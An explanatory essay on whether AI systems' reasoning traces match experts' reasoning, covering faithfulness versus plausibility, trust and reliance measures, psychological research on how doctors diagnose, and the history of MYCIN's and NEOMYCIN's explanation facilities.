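# Machine Reasoning, Expert Reasoning and the Design of Explanations

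## What does it mean for a machine's reasoning to match an expert's?

Many AI systems give reasons along with their answers. A medical program may list the rules behind a diagnosis, as MYCIN did in the 1970s, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text piece by piece) may write out its working before giving an answer. A system's reasoning trace is the set of steps it records or writes as leading to its answer. People read these traces to decide whether to act on the answer, and developers often present them as expert reasoning. Whether that description is accurate depends on what the trace is compared with.

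Dr. CaBot, a diagnostic system from Harvard Medical School, is modelled on the case conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923, in which a physician receives the description of a puzzling patient and argues towards a diagnosis in front of colleagues. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The program fetches two similar cases from a store of more than 6,000 to serve as examples, runs up to 25 searches over some 1.6 million abstracts of clinical papers, and writes a differential diagnosis, which discusses the candidate diseases and the argument for each. It then turns the text into narrated slides. According to Harvard Medical School, the narration lasts about five minutes and includes "um", "uh" and "you know".

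Five internists read 62 of these discussions, one by the program and one by the original physician for each of 31 cases, without knowing who had written them. They correctly identified the author as the program or a physician 16 times out of 62. Random guessing would have given about 31 correct answers, so it isn't quite right to call the texts indistinguishable, as Buckley and colleagues do. The internists seem to have noticed a difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. One found "human speech patterns" in a text by the program and "AI speech patterns" in the physician's. On a subset of 44 texts, they also rated the program higher for overall quality, justification of each candidate disease, citations and engaging a learner.

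Buckley and colleagues write that they designed the system to emulate the actual reasoning process of an expert diagnostician. The blinded test can't settle whether it does, because it compared one piece of finished prose with another. Nobody checked the program's text against its computation, or against what the physician was thinking while working on the case. They also write that these conferences show "an idealized process of expert reasoning rather than real-life diagnosis".

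### Three comparisons

Someone who asks whether a machine reasons like an expert may be comparing the machine's displayed steps with its own computation, with the expert's thinking, or with the explanation the expert would give someone else.

Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation reports what actually produced the system's answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a reader. They give the example of a system in which one part makes the decision and a text generator, trained on explanations written by people, justifies it afterwards. Training makes the generator sound more like its human examples but doesn't tie its text to how the decision was made. Where an explanation has legal consequences, Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful one may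 be the worst case. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the same concern about language models, because training on human ratings may conflict with faithful explanation and most evaluations measure only plausibility. Researchers can't observe a language model's decision process directly, so they have to use proxies. These rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026).

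Expert match is how closely a system's reasoning resembles a skilled person's on the same problem. Evidence for it has to come from experts at work, for instance from think-aloud protocols, which record what people say while they solve a problem. Agreement on the final answer isn't enough, because a program and a person may reach the same diagnosis by different reasoning. In *Explaining reasoning*, a review of explanation in the rule-based programs of the time, Southwick (1991) observed that such a program generally searches its knowledge exhaustively, while a person leaps to a hypothesis on incomplete information.

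Experts' explanations also differ from their reasoning. A physicist may tell children that centrifugal force pushes them outwards on a roundabout, knowing that it is not a true force. Southwick uses centrifugal force to argue that an explanation can be useful without being completely true, so long as it fits the listener's picture of the subject. BLAH, a program from 1980, took a step in this direction by reasoning from one body of knowledge and generating its explanations from another, which represented the user's view. The result is a reconstructed explanation, composed for the reader instead of copied from the system's steps.

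A system can pass any one of these comparisons and fail the other two. A program might try 400 rules in a fixed order, print every rule that applied, including book-keeping rules, and end at lupus. The printout is faithful, but no rheumatologist thinks that way or would present a case that way. A second system might use a statistical classifier to pick the diagnosis and a text generator, trained on think-aloud protocols, to add a monologue full of hunches and false starts. The monologue might closely resemble a rheumatologist's thinking, but it would not describe what the classifier did, and no doctor would give it to a colleague as an explanation. If the generator had learned from published case conferences instead, it would produce an orderly argument that a doctor might gladly present. That argument would still not describe what the classifier did, and it would be much tidier than the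 doctor's own thoughts. Dr. CaBot has done well on the comparison with how doctors present cases, but whether it passes the other two is still unknown.

What matters in an explanation depends on why someone wants it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several purposes, drawn from research on how people explain things to each other: learning something for future decisions, checking that the explainer understands correctly, correcting the explainer, assigning blame, and persuading. A medical student may learn well from a good expert explanation even if it has little to do with the program's computation. A hospital trying to find out why a program missed a tumour needs a faithful explanation. Plausibility mostly serves persuasion, and the same paper treats it as an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation.

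Reports of results can easily confuse different ways of comparing a machine's reasoning with an expert's. DeepRare, a system for diagnosing rare diseases, gives a ranked list of candidates, each with a chain of reasoning linked to medical sources. The abstract of *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts agreed with 95.4% of the reasoning chains, but this figure measures the quality of the citations. Ten specialists reviewed 180 cases, with three specialists per case, and judged whether each reference was reliable and directly relevant to the system's diagnosis. An inference can be wrong even when the source it cites is sound, and the paper has some evidence of this. When specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from the top five, they attributed only 2.5% of the failures to bad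 links between evidence and conclusion. In 41%, the logic held together but the system had weighted the patient's signs wrongly, for example by giving too much weight to a common antibody result and too little to a far more informative enzyme level. Weighing signs is a large part of diagnosis, and a check on references would mostly miss errors in it.

### Rule traces and chains of thought

In a rule-based program, the trace is a list of the rules that ran. In Southwick's example of a car repair program, the user reports that the engine splutters, the program has a rule that a coughing engine may have a faulty filter, and the trace consists of the report, the rule and the conclusion. A longer trace can be a proof tree, a diagram that links each conclusion to the facts and the rule that yield it. If the program knows P, and has the rules "if P then R" and "if R then S", the tree has S at the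 top, R beneath it and P at the bottom. Such a trace is almost guaranteed to be faithful, since the program copies it from a record of its own run. But it can leave out what a mechanic would mention first, that a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor, because the program didn't need that fact to reach its conclusion.

A chain of thought is a reasoning trace that a language model writes in ordinary language before its answer. If someone asks for the price of three £14 tickets with £5 off, the model may write that three tickets cost £42, that the discount brings this down to £37, and then answer £37. An instruction as simple as "let's think step by step" can be enough to produce one. In other variants, the model writes a plan and then carries it out, splits the problem into smaller ones, or produces several chains and keeps the answer that most of them reach. A rule trace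 is a log, but a chain of thought is newly written text, so experiments are needed to find out whether the steps it describes led to the answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, do not treat such traces as faithful records of a model's computation. They also distinguish the trace from how it is shown to users, because even an accurate and faithful trace can make it hard for a reader to find the mistake.

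### Trust, reliance and a worked example

Trust and reliance describe different effects that a trace can have on its reader. Trust here means a person's stated belief that the system is dependable. (Psychologists often define it more broadly; *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party.) Reliance is how often the person acts on the system's answer. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) stresses that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. People may follow a program they distrust because they are short of time, or overrule one they trust because they are confident in their own judgement.

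The simplest measure of reliance is the share of answers that people accept. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two others. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the machine's, and the weight of advice is how far they move towards the machine's answer on a continuous scale. None of these measures depends on whether the machine was right, but the terms overreliance and under-reliance do. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer from the system, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

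Even appropriate reliance is awkward to measure. A person who already had the right answer before seeing the machine agree may not have relied on it at all. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies, ten of which deal with this by counting only cases where either the person or the machine starts out right and the other wrong. That requires asking people for their own answer before they see the machine's. Sixteen of the 22 studies report the accuracy of the final decisions, but accuracy alone can mislead, as a small calculation shows.

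Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person accepts or rejects each answer. Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 60 (75%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 10 (50%) | 19 (95%) |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 1 |
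| Correct judgements, out of 100 | 60 + 10 = 70 | 76 + 1 = 77 |

Accuracy has gone up by seven points, and a study that reported nothing else would count the explanations a success. But the person now accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate of 95%, and so no longer tells them apart at all. Schoeffer and colleagues give the general formula for this situation. If the AI is right with frequency *p*, and a person who can't tell good answers from bad accepts a share *A* of them, the expected accuracy is

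*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.8 and *A* at 0.95, this comes to 0.77, the same as the score of the person in the example. As long as the AI is right more than half the time, the figure increases with *A*, so anything that makes people say yes more often, including a confident tone, will raise accuracy.

Without explanations, the person accepted 70 of the 100 answers and made 70 correct judgements. By the same formula, accepting 70 at random would have given 62, so their own discernment added eight correct judgements, an advantage they lost when they had explanations. In both conditions they would have done better by accepting every answer, which gives 80 correct judgements.

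Whether the change is still an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With the explanations, the person rejected 16 fewer right answers but accepted nine more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times the harm of rejecting a right one, the person was better off without the explanations. In medicine that ratio could easily be higher.

One objection to grading people this way is that they can't know whether an answer will turn out to be right when they decide whether to accept it. For this reason, Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, prefer to grade reliance by strategy, where deferring is appropriate whenever the AI can be expected to do better than the person, rather than by outcome, where accepting an answer is appropriate only if it turns out to be right. Judged by strategy, a person who would get fewer than 80 of these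 questions right alone should accept all 100 answers, and the seven extra correct judgements in the example come from moving most of the way to that policy. Telling people that the AI is right 80% of the time might have had the same effect.

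## How do experts reason, and can they say how?

To judge whether a machine reasons like an expert, we first need an account of how experts reason. Psychologists have sought one by studying chess players, fire commanders and stockbrokers. Much of the research has also been on doctors, whose work is the closest to what diagnostic programs do.

### Method or knowledge

In the 1970s Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka, at Michigan State University, looked for the method that makes a good diagnostician. They observed doctors questioning actors who played patients, and published the results in 1978. They had in mind hypothetico-deductive reasoning, in which a doctor forms several competing hypotheses from the first few cues, collects data to confirm or refute each one, and thinks of new ones if none survives. They expected experts to do this better than novices. *Problem solving skills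 versus knowledge acquisition* (Servant-Miklos, 2018) reports that they found no evidence that experts were better at generating hypotheses. Success depended on how much the doctor already knew about the kind of disease in question. *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization* (Sprafka, 1973), a dissertation from the same project, had already reported that it made little difference whether people formed their first hypothesis early or late, or formed many or few.

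Ordinary doctors also guess at diagnoses early. *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice* describes 62 consultations between simulated patients and 37 doctors (18 family physicians and 19 general internists). The doctors consistently had several diagnoses in mind early on and used them to decide what to ask.

Howard Barrows, a neurologist who co-wrote that study, believed that medical schools could teach this process largely apart from the facts of any particular disease. McMaster University in Canada rebuilt its medical course around this idea between 1977 and 1984. In 1993, after many of its students had failed the national exam, it switched to a course that put more emphasis on content, as Servant-Miklos recounts. One school's exam results are weak evidence, but they agree with Elstein's findings.

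### Forward reasoning, scripts and recognition

In 1986 Patel and Groen gave seven cardiologists a written case of an infection of the heart's lining and asked them to explain the underlying disease process and give a diagnosis. Those who diagnosed it correctly reasoned purely forward in their explanations, from the facts in the text through causal rules to the disease. Those who got it wrong mixed forward and backward reasoning, sometimes working back from a broad hypothesis to the facts, and sometimes brought in irrelevant rules.

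Everyone in the study was a specialist, so the contrast is between those who got the answer right and those who got it wrong, not between experts and novices. The result seems to conflict with Elstein's, since testing a hypothesis means working backwards from it. The difference in tasks may partly explain this. A doctor facing a patient needs a hypothesis to decide what to ask next, whereas a reader with the whole case on paper has nothing left to ask. Another possible reason is that Patel and Groen analysed the specialists' explanations, which needn't follow the order of the thoughts behind them.

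Henk Schmidt and other researchers proposed that experienced doctors store what they know about each familiar disease in an illness script with three parts. *‘Tell me what you know’* (Valente, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) lists these as the enabling conditions that make a particular patient susceptible, the fault in the body, and the consequences that the doctor can observe. Experts make more use of the enabling conditions than novices do. They also condense long causal stories into single terms, such as "atherosclerosis", which can stand for several sentences about how deposits build up in an artery. As a result, doctors midway through training give more elaborate accounts of disease mechanisms than either beginners or experts, so a long, detailed chain of reasoning is a poor sign of expertise.

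Valente and colleagues tried to observe scripts as they form. They gave students at seven Brazilian medical schools five minutes to type everything they knew about a disease. For heart attacks, the median number of correct ideas was 8 among first-year students and 18 among fifth-years, and most of the difference had appeared by the third year, when clinical teaching begins. The older students also grouped their ideas more by topic. Condensed terms were rare in every year, but students told to write down everything have little reason to use them, and two coders often disagreed about which terms qualified. Only about one in eight of the students invited took part, and the researchers compared students in different years instead of following the same students over time.

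Gary Klein and colleagues found something similar outside medicine when they interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions at past fires. The commanders said they had rarely weighed one option against another. Instead, they recognised the kind of fire they were facing, and a typical response came to mind with it. They then imagined carrying out that response and went ahead if they saw no problem. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision.

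One expert can use both recognition and hypothesis testing. *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, a review Elstein later co-wrote, sets out the view that experienced doctors test hypotheses only in difficult cases and otherwise rely on recognising patterns. It is less clear whether they match a new patient against a particular patient they remember or a general picture of the disease, and the review finds evidence for both.

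### The same patient, seen twice

Suppose a 58-year-old man who takes a thiazide, a common pill for high blood pressure, wakes at three in the morning with severe pain at the base of his big toe. The joint is red, hot and swollen. He spent the previous day drinking at a wedding.

A medical student might reason through the case step by step. Heat, redness and swelling mean inflammation. Inflammation in a single joint can come from an injury, an infection or crystals. The man remembers no injury. Uric acid forms crystals in joints, thiazides make the kidneys retain uric acid, and alcohol also raises its level. So the likely cause is uric acid crystals, which would make this gout. The student hasn't ruled out infection, and may or may not remember to go back to it.

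An experienced doctor may think of gout before the man has finished his first sentence. His age, his pill and the wedding are enabling conditions, the crystals are the fault, and sudden pain at night in that joint is a typical consequence. The doctor then considers similar conditions that would be dangerous to miss, above all an infected joint, which can suffer permanent damage within days. The doctor asks about fever, shivering, recent cuts and earlier attacks and, if the answers are worrying, draws fluid from the joint and has it examined for crystals and bacteria.

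Now suppose the man has a temperature of 38.6°C and a cut on his foot. *Hypothesis Generation and the Coordination of Theory and Evidence* reports that when evidence goes against beginners' first idea, they modify the idea, ignore the evidence, or reinterpret the evidence to fit. More advanced students kept several hypotheses in play, each covering part of the data. A beginner might attribute the fever to gout, and this reinterpretation is hard to catch because gout can cause a fever. The experienced doctor also knows this but still takes the fluid sample.

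If the student and the doctor both wrote down their reasoning, the student's would look more thorough and would be easier to convert into a proof tree. If asked to teach the case, the doctor might well give an explanation close to the student's, including the uric acid and the kidneys, without having gone through any of it at the bedside.

### Invented reasons and spoken thoughts

Most doctors who diagnose gout would have an answer if asked afterwards how they knew. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people often produce such answers by judging what could plausibly have led them to their conclusion, without consulting any memory of their own thinking.

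In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when the interviewer suggested it. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students gave other reasons for their choices, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

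A third experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, tests most directly where people's explanations come from. Women read a job application in which the experimenters had varied five details, including whether the applicant had spilled coffee during her interview. They rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Their reports matched the real effects very closely for ratings of her intelligence (a correlation of 0.94) but not for how much they liked her (−0.31). Other people, who had only heard the details described in general terms, gave almost the same answers as the women. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were drawing on shared beliefs about what influences people. Critics have since disputed the experiment's statistics.

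Most of the participants in these studies were students or shoppers making everyday judgements, and Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. They also accept that their results can't show that people are never accurate. They have less evidence on experts, and it is somewhat more favourable to self-reports. Earlier researchers had asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how much weight they gave to each piece of information, then compared the answers with weights inferred from their decisions. There were serious discrepancies, but almost every study found some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to training, since these experts could have recited the weights from their textbooks without introspecting.

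Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that the timing of the report and the wording of the question matter a great deal. People who think aloud during a task report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory. People who answer questions later have to retrieve it, and if they can't, they infer it. Many of the questions in the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, such as how someone would have behaved under different conditions, had no answer in memory. Reports made during a task have a much better record. In one card-sorting experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) also found that reports made during decisions generally did better than later ones and revealed more of the intermediate steps.

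Both sides discuss a puzzle that Norman Maier set in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both, and the task was to tie them together. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and within 45 seconds they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third later mentioned his hint, which Nisbett and Wilson take as evidence that people can't tell what prompted their ideas. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. Those who didn't mention it had experienced the solution as arriving all at once.

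Expert recognition also arrives all at once. Ericsson and Simon accept that recognition and well-practised skills often leave only their result in short-term memory, so there is nothing else to report. They cite chess grandmasters, who tend not to voice the information that leads them straight to a move. Their own evidence comes mostly from puzzles, card sorting and memory tasks, and includes few experts at work. Their theory predicts that a doctor thinking aloud about the man with the sore toe would say "gout", say little about how the idea came up, and then give a fairly good record of the checks for infection.

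So the two papers disagree less about experts than their titles suggest. Neither gives much reason to trust an expert's later account of how they recognized a situation. This is a problem for Klein's findings, which rest on what commanders remembered about past fires. *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases*, which used an interview technique that grew out of Klein's work, acknowledges both the risk of faulty recall and the difficulty of putting tacit knowledge into words. Builders of early medical programs had the same difficulty, and William Clancey found that physicians struggled to justify their own rules. Think-aloud protocols are better evidence, but they are likely to be least detailed at the moment of recognition, so any comparison of people with language models that relies on them has the same gap.

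### Thirteen radiologists explain

Explaining is easier to study than thinking because it can be observed directly. In *Cognitive Differences in Human and AI Explanation*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2022) observed seven fully qualified radiologists and six residents still training in the specialty. Over a video call, each interpreted about 12 chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 patients. Before each image, the researchers told them to explain it as if to another qualified radiologist, a resident or a medical student. The intended listener was never present to interrupt or show confusion.

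| Average per explanation | To a radiologist | To a resident | To a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 110 | 151 | 280 |
| Remarks on how to recognise a finding | 0.23 | 0.78 | 1.85 |
| Remarks on how to read an X-ray or what to do next | 0.31 | 0.53 | 2.67 |
| Hedging score | 8.0 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| Hedging score per 100 words | 7.2 | 6.9 | 4.5 |

Explanations to students were two and a half times as long as those to colleagues, and much of the extra material was teaching that went beyond the patient in question. The hedging score counts expressions of doubt such as "likely", giving more weight to those that convey more uncertainty. Kaufman and Kirsh report that the score was highest for students, but dividing it by the number of words, as in the last row, reverses the order because the explanations to students were so much longer.

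The radiologists hedged at nearly every stage, and their hedges give information that a single figure such as "COVID-19, 90%" leaves out. Doubt about whether a shadow is real may call for another scan, while doubt about what a real shadow means may call for a different test or a second opinion. Kaufman and Kirsh contrast the radiologists' explanations with heat maps, which colour the regions of an image that counted most in a program's classification but don't show why they matter or in what order to look at them. They didn't show the radiologists any heat maps, so we can't tell from the study whether explanations more like human ones would earn more trust.

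The explanations tended to follow the same order. The speaker pointed to a region, named the finding ("ground glass opacity", a hazy patch), inferred a disease from it and often suggested what to do next. But two participants described quite different ways of reaching their conclusions. One started with a hypothesis based on the patient's circumstances and searched the image for evidence. The other looked for areas that seemed "off" and built a hypothesis from those. These are self-reports made after the fact, so they may be inaccurate. If they are roughly right, similar explanations can come from different searches, and nobody could tell from the explanation alone which search took place.

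### Which expert, doing what?

Whether a program copies experts' thinking or their explanations matters in practice. A program that copied the thinking might offer a one-word diagnosis followed by a few checks, which would help a colleague but be nearly useless to a student. One that copied the explanations would need information about its audience. In *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks*, Tesic and Hahn (2020) took the second approach, asking experts to explain conclusions drawn from networks of linked probabilities so that programs would have explanations to imitate. They report considerable uncertainty about what a good target explanation looks like.

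Whichever target a developer chooses, it will vary between experts. *The diagnostic process in primary care* (1987) compared internists with family physicians. The internists considered more hypotheses and more specific ones, and they tended to reach ideas close to the final diagnosis sooner. Their hypotheses were also less likely to occur to other physicians. A program that reasoned just like one of these internists could therefore seem quite unlike an expert to a family physician reading its trace.

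## Why did early expert systems explain themselves so poorly?

MYCIN, an early expert system, was one of the first programs to let people question its reasoning trace. Expert systems hold a specialist's knowledge, usually as if-then rules, and give advice on particular cases. A team at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to identify the bacteria causing a patient's blood infection or meningitis (inflammation of the membranes around the brain) and to recommend antibiotics. It did well in formal evaluations of its expertise, but its explanations were less successful, and William Clancey, a member of the team, spent years working out what was wrong with them.

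### WHY and HOW

MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To find out which organism was causing an infection, it looked up the rules with conclusions about organisms and tried to establish the conditions of each one. A condition could become a new goal with rules of its own, and the program settled some goals by asking the doctor. So each question it asked was meant to help establish a condition of a particular rule.

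According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, the explanation facility began as a debugging command, added by Edward Shortliffe, that displayed the current rule in program code. The team realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the system's question to a doctor. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY, which a user could repeat to move up from one goal to the next, and added HOW, which moved back down.

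*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how MYCIN explained its reasoning. As it ran, MYCIN kept a tree of its goals and noted at each one whether it had asked the user or tried rules, and which rules had failed. The team had written all the rules using 60 basic functions, each with a fill-in-the-blank English template, so the program could translate any rule into English without anyone writing text for it. When a user typed HOW to ask how it had established a bacterium's Gram stain (a standard laboratory test), MYCIN checked the tree and printed "You said so", with the number of the question the user had answered.

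Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), the paper that set out the problem, includes a longer exchange. MYCIN has already established that the patient, J. Smith, has bacterial meningitis. Its 23rd question is whether Smith is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The user types WHY three times before answering.

| | Purpose MYCIN gave | Rule it printed |
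|---|---|---|
| First WHY | To find out whether Smith is immunosuppressed | Rule 343: if Smith is not a compromised host, he is definitely not immunosuppressed |
| Second WHY | To find out whether Smith has received corticosteroids | Rule 395: if Smith is not immunosuppressed, he has definitely not received corticosteroids |
| Third WHY | To find out which organisms are causing the infection | Rule 543: in bacterial meningitis with only circumstantial evidence, corticosteroids are evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas* (0.1) |

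The user then answers no. The numbers are certainty factors, which express the strength of the evidence, with 1.0 for a definite conclusion. Clancey explains that in rules about causes, they usually combine how likely an organism is with how important it is for the treatment to cover it, so a doctor who reads "0.4" can't tell how much of it is probability.

The exchange is faithful to what MYCIN did, which was to try Rule 543 and reach question 23 through Rules 395 and 343. But a doctor might still wonder what steroids have to do with *E. coli*, and why the program asks a broader question instead of asking about steroids. The broader question saves time because a "no" rules out several narrower possibilities at once. Rules 343 and 395 exist to save that time, but on the screen they look just like Rule 543, which carries the medical evidence.

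The shortcut is also risky, because if the user forgets about the steroids and answers no, MYCIN concludes that there definitely were none and doesn't ask about them. A user who remembered them later could find the mistake with some persistence. When asked whether it had considered steroids, the program replied that Rule 543 could have used them but that the condition was already known to be false. Two more questions led back to question 23.

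MYCIN always interpreted WHY as "which rule needs this fact, and what does that rule conclude?" Davis pointed out that it could not answer any other version of the question. The team later found that simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before. MYCIN also did not keep track of the dialogue, so users had to spell out each question in full.

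### What the rules left out

Clancey encountered the problem through his teaching program GUIDON, which was running by early 1979 and used MYCIN's rules to take medical students through cases. He expected this to be straightforward, since the rules came from experts and MYCIN could already explain itself.

Clancey's *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (1986) describes the exchange that changed his mind. A student suggested that a 34-year-old patient might have a *Neisseria meningitidis* infection, citing the patient's age. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this, even though MYCIN had a rule linking *Neisseria* to patients between 15 and 55. MYCIN hadn't applied the rule because some of its other conditions were still unknown, and GUIDON ignored evidence from rules that hadn't yet been applied.

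MYCIN's rule about alcoholism and meningitis also required the patient to be over 17, but only to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. The rules didn't mark which age conditions were evidence and which were safeguards like this one, so counting every condition as evidence wouldn't have solved the problem.

Some rules included no reason at all. Clancey's favourite example was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." (In later accounts he gives the age as seven.) In 1975 he understood every word of it but couldn't see why it was correct. Tetracycline, an antibiotic, binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without this information, so nobody had included it.

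A doctor who knows the reason for a rule also knows when to break it. If tetracycline is the only drug available and the infection could kill the child, treatment is worth the stained teeth. Clancey also gives an example in which the rules stop working. A form of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* once appeared around San Francisco in people who hadn't been to the inland valley where they would normally catch it, because unusual winds had carried the organism to them. Making sense of such cases requires an understanding of how the disease spreads, which a program with only a rule about travel lacks.

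It is hard to say how much of the reason an explanation should include. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could go on to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, and from there to theories of chemical bonding. Clancey thinks that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, which is why few readers ask why black teeth are bad. As with Southwick's centrifugal force, the familiar idea doesn't have to be true. Medical students used to imagine bacteria eating the glucose in spinal fluid to remember that low glucose there suggests bacterial meningitis, but biologists have since discredited that account.

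### Order without reasons

The order in which MYCIN did things was even harder to explain. Its rule about alcoholism, Rule 535, had five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

The order of a rule's conditions makes no logical difference, but MYCIN tested them in the order they were written, so the people who wrote the rules could use that order to control the program's behaviour. By putting meningitis before bacterial meningitis, they made MYCIN work from general categories of disease to specific ones. A teacher would want to point out this diagnostic strategy to a student, but the program had no record of it, or even of the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

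MYCIN had no reason, even a hidden one, for the order in which it tried rules that served the same goal. It tried them by number, which was the order in which the team had entered them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) calls this order "completely arbitrary". In one consultation the program asked about brain surgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, a throat infection, an ear infection, removal of the spleen, and burns. Alcohol and removal of the spleen both bear on the same bacterium, but MYCIN asked three other questions between them. If a doctor had asked why one question came before another, the true answer would often have been that the team had entered its rule first.

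The order had no medical content, so an accurate explanation of it couldn't have had any either, however well it was worded.

Davis had already tried to give MYCIN some strategy by adding meta-rules, which are rules about which other rules to try first. For an abscess in the pelvis, one meta-rule put rules mentioning one family of bacteria before rules mentioning another. It was based on the general principle that a doctor should consider common causes first, but it didn't include that principle, just as the tetracycline rule didn't mention the drug's effect on teeth.

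### Four kinds of knowledge

Clancey sorted the knowledge an explanation might need into four layers. An inference rule links data to a conclusion. Support justifies that link, often with a causal account. Structure groups facts and diseases into categories, which lets a doctor find the right rule. Strategy sets which goals and hypotheses to pursue, and in what order.

| Layer | Steroids and meningitis | Tetracycline |
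|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Look for factors that widen the range of possible causes | Check for reasons against a drug before prescribing it |
| Structure | Steroids are one of the things that make a patient a compromised host, and compromised hosts get unusual infections | Age is one of several patient factors that can rule out a drug |
| Inference rule | Steroids suggest *E. coli* and similar bacteria | Under 8, no tetracycline |
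| Support | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection | The drug binds to growing teeth and discolours them |

MYCIN represented only the inference rules explicitly. Some structure and strategy lay hidden in the order of conditions, and the support was missing.

The doctors often couldn't provide the support either, even for rules they believed in and followed. When they did give reasons, they were so slow and tentative that they clearly weren't reciting their usual steps. Clancey gives no numbers, so we don't know how common this was, but it fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people can report only the result of well-practised recognition.

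It also complicates the complaint against MYCIN. When the program went straight from steroids to *E. coli*, it was doing roughly what an expert does, and Clancey describes this basic link between data and hypothesis as psychologically valid. But MYCIN searched differently from experts. Both the similarity and the difference made its explanations worse.

Clancey considered fixing the explanations by writing the causal steps into the rules, but found that this would make the program worse at diagnosis. A doctor usually can't confirm each step by which a bacterium travelled through the body, and often infers the route only after identifying the organism. Experts turn to causal knowledge when something is odd (if a bacterium that normally lives in the mouth has reached the heart, they may ask about recent dental work) and when checking that a finished diagnosis makes sense. Clancey suspected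 that one set of rules might not be able both to diagnose efficiently and to serve as a model of the disease.

So he tried keeping the causal explanation separate. He wrote a small program that took the data used in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis and related them to the stages of an infection: an organism enters the body, reaches the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. MYCIN itself did not reason through these stages. For the rule about alcoholism, the program explained that alcoholics can breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that they are compromised hosts. Readers had to work out the remaining steps themselves, such as how the bacteria get from the lungs to the brain.

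### NEOMYCIN

Clancey rebuilt MYCIN to deal with strategy. Clancey and Letsinger report in *NEOMYCIN* that when experts thought aloud while working through cases MYCIN had also solved, they organised and used their knowledge differently from the program. MYCIN covered so few diseases that it could start at the top of its list and go through everything below, whereas a doctor had to suspect meningitis before considering it.

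NEOMYCIN instead starts from complaints such as a headache and fever. If a patient has a stiff neck and a headache, a trigger rule immediately suggests meningitis, much as experts reason forward from symptoms. This usually puts the program in the middle of its classification of diseases. It then moves up the classification to check whether the problem might be something quite different, such as an injury or a cancer, and down to narrow the diagnosis.

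The strategy is written as meta-rules that contain no medical terms. When two possible diseases differ in some feature, such as how far they have spread or how they develop over time, one meta-rule has the program ask a question that will distinguish them. The medical facts are stored separately, and the program looks them up when a meta-rule requires them. Rules that only reduce the number of questions asked, like those behind question 23, are now a separate type.

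This arrangement let Clancey, Diane Hasling and Glenn Rennels rewrite WHY and HOW so that the answers referred to the diagnostic task in progress, such as telling two groups of diseases apart, instead of the current rule. Their program mentioned a task if, for instance, it had turned to a new hypothesis there, but skipped tasks that merely applied a list of rules. According to Clancey, this worked well for keeping the explanations short.

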